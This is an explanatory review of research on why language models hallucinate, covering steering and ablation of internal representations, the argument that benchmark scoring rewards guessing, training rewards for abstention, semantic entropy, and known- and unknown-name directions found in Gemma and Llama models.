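# Whether editing a language model's internal representations can make it hallucinate

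## What hallucination is and how a model's internal states are edited

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. They sometimes invent facts that read as fluently as true ones, an error called hallucination. Researchers have begun to look for its causes inside the models by finding internal signals that accompany true or false answers, changing those signals while a model runs, and observing the effect on the output. Can such a change make a model hallucinate, and does it explain the hallucinations that occur without any editing?

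Editing a language model's internal representations can make it hallucinate. By strengthening signals that normally accompany a familiar name, researchers made Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku name a sport for "Michael Batkin", a person it otherwise declined to answer questions about. Edits to open models from Google and Meta have had similar effects. Whether such edits show how unedited models hallucinate is disputed, because unedited models may produce false answers in a different way.

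### Hallucination, fabrication and abstention

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. This definition includes both "false" and "unsupported" because researchers use the term in two ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it for plausible falsehoods, and they mention a common alternative that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A model that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has hallucinated only under the second definition.

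Fabrication is a narrower kind of hallucination, in which the model invents specifics about something it has no information on. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is hallucinating but not fabricating, because any large model has learned a great deal about Obama. Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls it knowledge refusal, to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request. Both kinds of refusal can begin with the same apology, so an edit that only suppressed apologies would increase fabrication without changing anything related to knowledge.

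Models still often fabricate answers when asked about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built a test set of more than 60,000 such terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded every candidate that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). They then asked 21 models about the rest and counted every response that did not abstain as a hallucination. Six widely used open models answered the full set. On average, they hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

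Error rates on the two kinds of question can differ widely within a single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, was wrong on 4% of existence questions about invented terms and 55% of questions about their meaning. The model seems able to detect that a term is spurious but to describe it anyway when the question presupposes that it exists, though a bias towards answering "no" to existence questions would produce part of this pattern. Low error rates also partly reflect a general tendency to abstain, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on real ones too. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain where a model working from memory does not.

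### Inside the model

A model represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer takes the vector at a token position, computes an update from it and adds the update back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream, and most later work has adopted the paper's terms. Because each layer affects later ones only by adding to this sum, researchers can split the final vector into the contributions of individual components and can also add a contribution of their own.

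Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, such as from the last token of a person's name to the end of the question, where the answer will begin. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

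A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to an identifiable property of the text, such as its language or the presence of a famous name. Many features correspond to directions in the residual stream, meaning fixed proportions among its numbers. A model appears to use more features than the residual stream has numbers, so the directions overlap and individual numbers are hard to interpret.

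A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained tool for untangling them. It rewrites the vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a dictionary direction, each a measures how active that direction is on the current text, and b is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of a's above zero. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a direction is active and give the direction a label, such as "unknown name". The label is their interpretation, and training does not guarantee that it is accurate.

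A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activity whether its answer is correct. To train one, researchers record the activity on many questions and mark which answers were correct. They often report the probe's performance as an AUROC, a score of how well a signal separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Here, a signal that tracks whether the model can answer correctly is called a self-assessment, a term that implies nothing about awareness.

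A good probe shows that information is present in a model's internal states, but not whether the model's output depends on it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, therefore treats a representation that predicts truth as a candidate place to intervene, and the intervention itself as the stronger test.

### Steering, worked by hand

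The commonest intervention is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

The vector x is the residual stream at some layer and token position, d is the direction, and α is a number that sets the strength and sign of the edit. The direction can be an entry from an SAE's dictionary, in which case steering turns one feature up or down. Researchers can also compute a direction by running the model on pairs of contrasting examples, such as an invented answer and an honest "I don't know", and averaging the differences in the model's activations.

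Suppose a residual stream x had only two numbers, the first measuring how familiar a name is and the second how unfamiliar. The rest of the model computes a score by subtracting the second number from the first. It answers if the score is above zero and abstains otherwise. For an obscure name with x = (1, 3), the score is 1 − 3 = −2, so the model abstains.

Adding the familiarity direction d = (1, 0) with strength α = 3 changes the vector to (4, 3) and the score to 4 − 3 = 1, so the model answers. The edit doesn't change the model's information about the person, so any specifics in the answer are fabrications. Any strength above 2 would have the same result.

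Researchers can approximate such a score for real models. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, take the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer and subtract the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can approximately divide this difference among the attention heads and MLP layers that produced it.

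Researchers can also remove a signal instead of adding one. This is called ablation, and it removes the contribution of a feature, neuron or component to see what depended on it. To ablate a direction, researchers measure how far x extends along it and subtract that much of the direction from x. In the toy model, removing the unfamiliarity direction turns (1, 3) into (1, 0), which raises the score to 1, so the model answers again.

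### What an edit can prove

Steering tests whether adding a signal is sufficient to cause a behaviour under the conditions of the test, though other signals may also be sufficient. Ablation tests whether a signal is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour stops. If the behaviour continues, the signal may still matter, because another part of the model may carry the same information. In the toy model, adding familiarity was sufficient for an answer, and the unfamiliarity signal was necessary for abstention.

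However, any disturbance might change a model's output, and a disrupted model may well stop abstaining. The standard safeguard is to repeat the edit with random directions of equal size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of which language a model writes in, points out that in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one. A random edit can therefore be just as large while barely moving the model's internal state along the chosen direction. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models choose in strategic games, reports that a large edit flipped the decision in 78–99% of cases, while a random edit of the same size flipped it in 10–30%. Without the control, a reader would have attributed that 10–30% to the chosen direction as well.

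Stricter controls exist. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours, hallucination among them, and compared each learned direction with three substitutes:

- random directions of equal length;
- directions built from the same example pairs, after a coin flip for each pair had decided which member counted as positive;
- random directions scaled until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real one did.

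The learned directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while all three substitutes had effects near zero. This kind of steering therefore does more than disturb the model in a general way. However, Raj's test used a choice between two answers. When the models wrote freely, the hallucination directions did not raise and lower the amount of invented content in the expected order.

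A direction may control the form of an answer without affecting its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested this by keeping a direction fixed and changing which answer stood for which meaning. On a dataset about social norms, the effect followed the original position in the answer list more than the meaning under all five rearrangements. Similarly, a direction that seems to make a model prefer invented answers could instead make it prefer a particular position in the list, such as option B.

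The size of the edit matters as much as its direction, because a large enough edit can flip the model's decision even along a direction that barely affects it. In the toy example, the direction (0.8, 0.6) favours answering only slightly. Pushing the vector (1, 3) along it at strength 3 gives a score of −1.4, so the model still abstains. At strength 30 the vector becomes (25, 21) and the score is 4, so the model answers.

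Real models also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it. Nguyen and colleagues show that when an addition is large enough, this rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream to almost nothing, including what the model had computed about the question. The next layer then responds almost only to the added direction.

The same value of α can be a strong edit in one layer or model and a weak one in another, because the typical length of the residual stream differs between them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore gives the strength of each edit as a fraction of that length. The best-known experiments on fabrication used strong edits by this measure. Ferrando and colleagues chose values of α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream at the relevant layers. If the added direction is perpendicular to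 the original vector, the edited vector is about 2.2 times as long as the original and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with it (1 would mean the same direction).

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models state their confidence, the edited internal states kept a similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long, which is within the model's variation from one ordinary question to the next. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, take another precaution by setting the internal support for a correct answer to the median level found in the model's own successful answers.

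A strong edit can still show that a direction influences the model's output, particularly when edits of the same size in random directions have no effect. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the model may never enter such a state without editing. To link an induced fabrication to natural ones, researchers also need to show that the signal has the suspect value when an unedited model makes an error, and that a modest correction prevents the error.

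### Four explanations and what they predict

The toy model can go wrong without any edit in four ways, and they correspond to the main explanations of hallucination.

The first is failed self-assessment, in which the signal itself is wrong. An obscure name produces the vector (4, 3) instead of (1, 3), perhaps because it resembles a famous name, and the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma and Llama models that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot. If such a feature activated for the wrong name, that would be an error of this type. If this account is right, the signal should indicate "can answer" just before natural errors, and restoring its proper value should make the model abstain again.

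Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and only incidentally whether the result is true. In Llama 3, detection methods separated correct answers from inventions with no basis in the model's associations at an AUROC of 0.86–0.93. For errors that rested on a strong association, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, the AUROC was 0.48–0.69, where 0.5 is chance. On this evidence, a model's self-assessment can miss errors of the second kind even when it is working as well as it ever does, so an edit that restores its usual value would not help with them.

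In a control failure, a model carries a signal that it should abstain but answers anyway. The toy vector has the correct value, (1, 3), but the later computation gives the second number only a fifth of its proper weight. The score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the model answers. Nguyen and colleagues defend an explanation of this kind for questions that have no available answer. It predicts that a probe will detect the signal during the error. Correcting the signal would not help because it is already correct, but an edit should work if it strengthens the components that act on the signal or exaggerates the signal itself. In the toy model, the second number would have to reach 5 before the model abstained.

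Over-compliance is a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as the more basic cause of risky guesses. In the toy model, over-compliance adds, say, 3 points towards doing what the user wants, which raises the score from −2 to 1 even though both signals are accurate. The same push would operate wherever pleasing the user conflicts with something else. Gao and colleagues therefore predict that editing the responsible neurons will also change how readily a model accepts a false premise, gives up a correct answer when the user objects, or helps with a harmful request. An edit that affects only name recognition should not change those behaviours.

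The remaining possibility is that a model guesses without any dedicated internal fault. Kalai and colleagues argue that training leaves models with facts they cannot tell from falsehoods, and that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but not lower it. Training under such a rule might set the toy model's bar for answering at −3 instead of zero. The model would then answer at a score of −2, with every part working as trained. Kalai and colleagues do not identify a component to edit, because their analysis does not depend on how a network is built.

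Steering could nonetheless change how often a guessing model answers, because whatever the model computes in order to answer or abstain must be somewhere in its activity. A successful edit therefore doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues. The edit's effect on correct answers is more informative. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 falsely, and an edit makes it abstain on half of them at random. False answers drop to 20, but correct answers drop to 30, so 40% of the remaining answers are still false. Huang therefore separates the share of questions answered, the error rate among the answers, and their product, the errors per question asked. If an edit only changes the threshold for answering, the number of correct answers lost for each false one removed depends on how well the model could already tell them apart. Repairing a faulty signal should remove more false answers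 for each correct one lost.

Different errors can have different explanations among these four, and more than one can apply to the same error. Gemma 3 12B may describe a nonexistent conference because its signal for unfamiliar names is weak. GPT-OSS 20B rejects most invented terms when asked whether they exist, so it may have an adequate signal but use it too little. Neither account fits the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because the name is familiar and the association is strong. Training that rewards guesses could also produce the push toward over-compliance. Those two explanations would then describe one cause at different stages of a model's history.

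## How guessing produces false answers without an internal fault

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. The first, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the text in a large collection. They prove that a base model that fits this text well will produce some false statements, even if the text contains none. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant and could remove these errors, but the main tests developers use to compare their models reward guessing. The *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on recent models.

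### From writing text to judging it

The proof compares two tasks: writing valid text, and judging whether a given text is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge. Suppose there are V valid texts and W plausible but false ones. The judge accepts a text if the model would write it with a probability above 1/W. Half of its test consists of texts from the same source as the training data, and half consists of false texts picked uniformly at random. The model's rate of false output then has a lower limit:

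error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/W − δ

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a false text, which happens only when the model writes that text with a probability above 1/W. The text makes up only 1/(2W) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

If the judge rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, still gives the texts below the threshold the right total probability. At most V of those texts are valid, and each gets at most 1/W, so together the valid ones get at most V/W. The rest falls on false texts. The term δ measures how far the model departs from calibration at this one threshold. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities.

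Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data, and people in the source text always answer such questions with a date. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364 because there are 364 wrong dates, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 0.5. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". The lower limit on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

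The judge makes few mistakes when the text follows a pattern the model can learn, such as spelling, so the limit is close to zero. The limit can also be high because a model handles available information badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted one.

### Facts that appear once

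For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a limit from the training data alone. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions. They also assume that the data contain no errors and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of examples whose question gets an answer nowhere else in the data, and w the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99%,

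error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose s is 20% for birthdays. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated base model must give false birthdays at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the third term is nearly 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%. As the data grow, the minimum approaches about 20%, the figure Kalai and colleagues quote.

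A model can memorise the birthdays of people who appear once in the data, so its errors need not concern them. The share of once-seen facts estimates how often the next question will concern someone missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

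Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in small models. They trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also fine-tuned neural language models on invented biographies and repeated some examples to disturb the models' calibration, which affected hallucination but did not reliably reduce it. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in the small T5 model. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, though early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

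The limit applies to base models because pretraining makes them calibrated. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated, with a large δ. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues hold that it could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by other theorists that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, where hallucination means any output that differs from the correct one. Under that definition, "I don't know" is usually a hallucination, so the proof doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues.

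Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that produces statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, even if it is not calibrated. More data alone does not solve the problem. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, where a model can work out an unseen answer from a rule.

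### Why tests reward a guess

Ordinary scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions an abstention could still score lower than an answer containing factual errors. Kalai and colleagues add that making models more capable will not remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no available answer.

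Their alternative is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the preprint misprints it as 2). A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At p = 0.6 an answer is worth −0.6 points, so the model should abstain, although under ordinary scoring the same answer is worth 0.6.

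Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers everything, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong on average. If it abstains on the 40 harder questions, it averages 54 right and 6 wrong. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, guessing scores 66 and abstaining scores 54. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores −36 and abstaining scores +36.

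Kalai and colleagues found such a case in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% wrongly, because it abstained on most of the rest. They then told both models that errors carried no penalty and asked for their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

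An instruction alone thus nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's errors, with no edit to its internal states. The figures also show that the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. About 43% of the answers it originally gave were correct. When it guessed on a further 62% of the questions, its accuracy across all questions rose by only 6 points. If its original answers stayed much the same, only about one in ten of the extra guesses were right.

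However, stating the penalty did not make models good at deciding when to answer. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero on average, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that estimated its chances correctly and followed the stated rule would not average below zero. So either the models' estimates were too high or they had too little effect on the decision to answer. Training that rewards guesses could produce both problems, and the statistical account does not distinguish them.

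The experiment also tested a simple remedy in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered every model's accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), which would discourage a developer from adopting it. With the penalty stated, the remedy improved all four models' scores. Their scores also improved when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

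### Does training follow the reward?

A benchmark can affect a model only through its developers' choices, so the scoring argument needs evidence that training rewards change how often a model abstains. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. The trained models abstained on at most 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. With this change, three of the models abstained on 79–85% of the same word problems, but the smallest abstained on only 4%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 10 points. The unanswerable problems are unanswerable because of what their text says or omits, so the experiment shows less about whether a model can notice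 that it lacks a fact.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, included factual questions and trained one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the user stated. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust how often it answered, but its accuracy at the highest threshold was below the required 90%.

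Earlier attempts at this had failed, and He and colleagues identified a reason. A common training method compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong ones get −1 and the abstentions +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so increasing the penalty doesn't change what the model learns. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty could also go too far and make a model abstain on everything, while right-or-wrong rewards eliminated abstention entirely.

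It is less certain whether such rewards explain fabrication in released models. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment. In a test with 900 questions and twelve versions of open models, Naboulsi found that post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had preregistered a prediction that the increase would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not. Asking for citations also increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. Rewarded guessing could explain this, but so could a habit of following instructions, which is closer to over-compliance.

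Another objection is that developers may still let models guess even with better tests. Wei Xing, writing in *The Conversation*, argues that users want confident answers and that estimating uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. The two-answer remedy does need extra computation. The model described by He et al. decides within a single response, which partly answers the objection about computation but not the one about what users want. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

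### Three meanings of "random error"

Calling a model's guess "random" can mean three things. First, the choice may be arbitrary, because several answers are plausible and nothing the model has learned favours the true one. Second, the answer to the same question may vary between samples, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Third, the computation may be noisy, for example when rounding differences slightly change the model's internal numbers on identical input.

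Arbitrary choice and variation between samples can occur separately. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. In this case, the choice of date was arbitrary and also varied between samples. If the software had always taken the most probable token, the model would probably have repeated one date, which would be just as arbitrary. The statistical account requires only arbitrary choice, and a computation without noise can still end in a guess.

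Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, uses variation between samples to detect arbitrary choices. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers sample several answers to a question, and a second model groups together answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

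semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their entropy is 0. If they split eight to two between two meanings, it is 0.50, and if they give ten different birthdays, it is 2.30. High values suggest what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines as arbitrary and incorrect outputs.

Semantic entropy is low when a model confidently repeats one false answer, and it can be high when a model is asked to name any prime number, simply because many answers are correct. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the method does not separate uncertainty about the facts from variation that the question allows. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* adds that small disturbances to a model can shift the underlying probabilities, which makes the score less reliable. Semantic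 entropy is still a standard baseline, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes it.

The main practical drawback of semantic entropy is that it requires many samples. Later researchers therefore trained probes to predict it from a model's internal states during a single answer, as *ShED-HD* (2025) describes. *SEReDeEP* (2025) puts the loss of precision at only about 10%. A model's activity during one answer thus contains information about how much its other answers to the same question would vary.

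### Guessing despite a signal of ignorance

Such a signal is compatible with the claim that models guess because they cannot distinguish true statements from false ones. A model may have a clear signal that it lacks information about the person and still be unable to identify which of 365 dates is correct.

In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues construct a model that gives false answers without an internal fault. They use it to show that the once-seen limit is nearly as high as it could be. The model is calibrated and memorises every answer in its training data. For a question whose answer never appeared there, it abstains as often as the source text does and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. If the source text gives a date for 90% of birthday questions, the model invents a date for 90% of the unfamiliar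 people it is asked about. It separates familiar from unfamiliar questions perfectly, but it still guesses because calibration requires it to answer that often.

An edit that made this model abstain on every unfamiliar question would remove all its false birthdays, but it would also remove one correct guess for every 364 errors. Another model could produce the same output probabilities without having one component that marks questions as unfamiliar, so the same edit would have no component to change. The theorem gives both models the same error rate because it concerns only their outputs. It is also compatible with Gao and colleagues' claim that neurons linked to hallucination arise in pretraining, but it does not predict that such neurons exist.

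## Directions for known and unknown names in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando and colleagues, working mainly with Gemma 2, made the best-known attempt to cause fabrication by editing a model's internal representations. Strengthening the direction they found for unknown names made the model decline to answer almost every question, but strengthening the direction for known names made it answer only slightly more often. Later experiments confirmed that both directions exist and that the unknown-name direction steers the model strongly, but they cast doubt on how much an unedited model relies on either.

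### Finding the directions

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its answers with the database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

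These labels describe what a particular model can recall, not how famous a name is. The paper acknowledges that they are approximate. A model can guess a song's genre without any information about the song, and it can have information about a player that the questions don't cover.

The researchers then ran the base model on sentences containing the names. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to split it into features. For every feature in every layer, they computed a separation score:

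separation score = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature on each kind of name by taking the share of unknown names that activated it and subtracting the share of known names that did. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.70 for players. They ranked features by their lowest score across players, films, songs and cities, to favor features that work for all four. If that feature scored 0.45 for films, 0.40 for songs and 0.30 for cities, it would rank above one that scored 0.95 for players but only 0.05 for cities. To find a known-name feature, they reversed the subtraction. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

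The scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B and levelled off around layer 9 of 26. The highest-scoring unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown", on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". It was also active on 53% of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, while the known-name feature was active on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. The unknown-name features may have missed some songs because their titles had appeared in older text.

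Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features only track how hard tokens are to predict, since obscure names tend to contain hard-to-predict tokens. On a large sample of web text, the correlation between token predictability and feature activity in Gemma 2 2B was 0.07 for the known-name feature and zero for the unknown-name feature.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested both features on 800 names not used to select them. The known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the unknown-name feature. However, the known-name feature was less effective for steering.

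### Forcing abstention and forcing fabrication

Ferrando and colleagues tested steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. They added one of the directions at the last token of the name and at the template tokens that follow the question. They counted a response as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". For comparison, they steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same layer and strength.

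Adding the unknown-name direction raised the abstention rate to nearly 100% for all four kinds of name, and could make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction lowered the rate only slightly, but it produced some clear fabrications. For example, the unedited model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, while the steered model called him a professional baseball player and gave a date.

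A third edit, a permanent form of ablation, changed the model's weights so that no attention head or MLP could write along the unknown-name direction. Abstention fell sharply, much more than with the first two edits, and the model then answered many questions about names it could not recall facts about. The paper reports no matching test with a random direction removed from the weights, though removing one arbitrary direction out of 2,304 would normally change little.

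Adding a direction therefore worked far better for forcing abstention than for forcing fabrication. Part of the difference may come from the unedited model's abstention rate, which was only 33% when Che and Li repeated the test on 400 questions. That left twice as much room for an increase as for a decrease. Abstention may also depend mainly on the unknown-name signal, which remains when researchers add the known-name direction. The large effect of removing the unknown-name direction fits this explanation.

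Ferrando and colleagues found weaker effects in larger models. The pattern in Gemma 2 9B was similar but less pronounced. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-name direction increased abstention. Removing that direction from the weights reduced abstention, but adding the known-name direction did not.

The measured effect also depends on how abstentions are counted. Che and Li used a steering strength of 400, the lower end of the original range. Abstention rose from 32.5% to 92.3% under the original phrase-matching rule, but from 33% to 79% when another language model classified each full response. They had checked that model's labels against those of two people. At least 53 of the 400 steered responses contained an abstention phrase but weren't real abstentions, for instance because they went on to give an answer.

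Examples in the original paper show that steering that makes a model abstain at one strength can allow it to fabricate at a higher one. When asked for the birthplace of a player named Leo Barnhorst, Gemma 2 2B invented "Berlin, Germany" without any edit. At steering strengths of 200 to 400, it abstained. At 500, it described Barnhorst as a professional soccer player, although the name came from a list of basketball players.

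### How the directions affect recall

Ferrando and colleagues also investigated how these directions might affect the retrieval of facts. They first located the parts of Gemma that carry facts from a name to the answer. To do this, they ran the model on a question about a known name, copied its internal activity piece by piece into a run with an unknown name, and measured how far each piece moved the output towards the known name's answer. The results suggested the following sequence:

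1. Early attention heads gather the tokens of the name into the residual stream at its last token.
2. Later attention heads, working at the end of the prompt, attend to that token and copy facts from it.
3. The copied facts raise the logits of suitable answers.

Two of the later attention heads in Gemma 2 2B were important for all four kinds of name. Their outputs favoured words such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic". Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

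How much a head attends to an earlier position depends on how well that position's vector, called a key, matches a vector from the current position, called a query. The model computes the key from the residual stream, so adding a direction at the name changes the name's key. Attention depends exponentially on the match, so even a small change can matter. If the name has a match score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, the name gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, of the head's attention. If an edit lowers the name's score to −1, its share falls to 27%, and the head copies much less from it.

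Steering changed attention to names as this account predicts. Adding the unknown-name direction at the last token of a known name reduced attention to the name, and adding the known-name direction at an unknown name increased it. These tests used a strength of 100 in the Gemma models, at most a quarter of the strength used to force abstention. The researchers compared each direction with ten random SAE features over 100 prompts. The known-name direction raised attention significantly more than the random feature in all ten comparisons in each Gemma model, and in seven of ten in Llama. The unknown-name direction lowered attention significantly more than the random feature in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B did so in nine of ten.

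This evidence supports the link between the directions and attention better than it supports the later steps. The researchers measured how much the heads attended to the name after steering, and inferred the effect on the facts retrieved. They did not trace how reduced attention would lead to abstention, and a model that retrieves nothing about a player could still guess a birthplace instead of abstaining.

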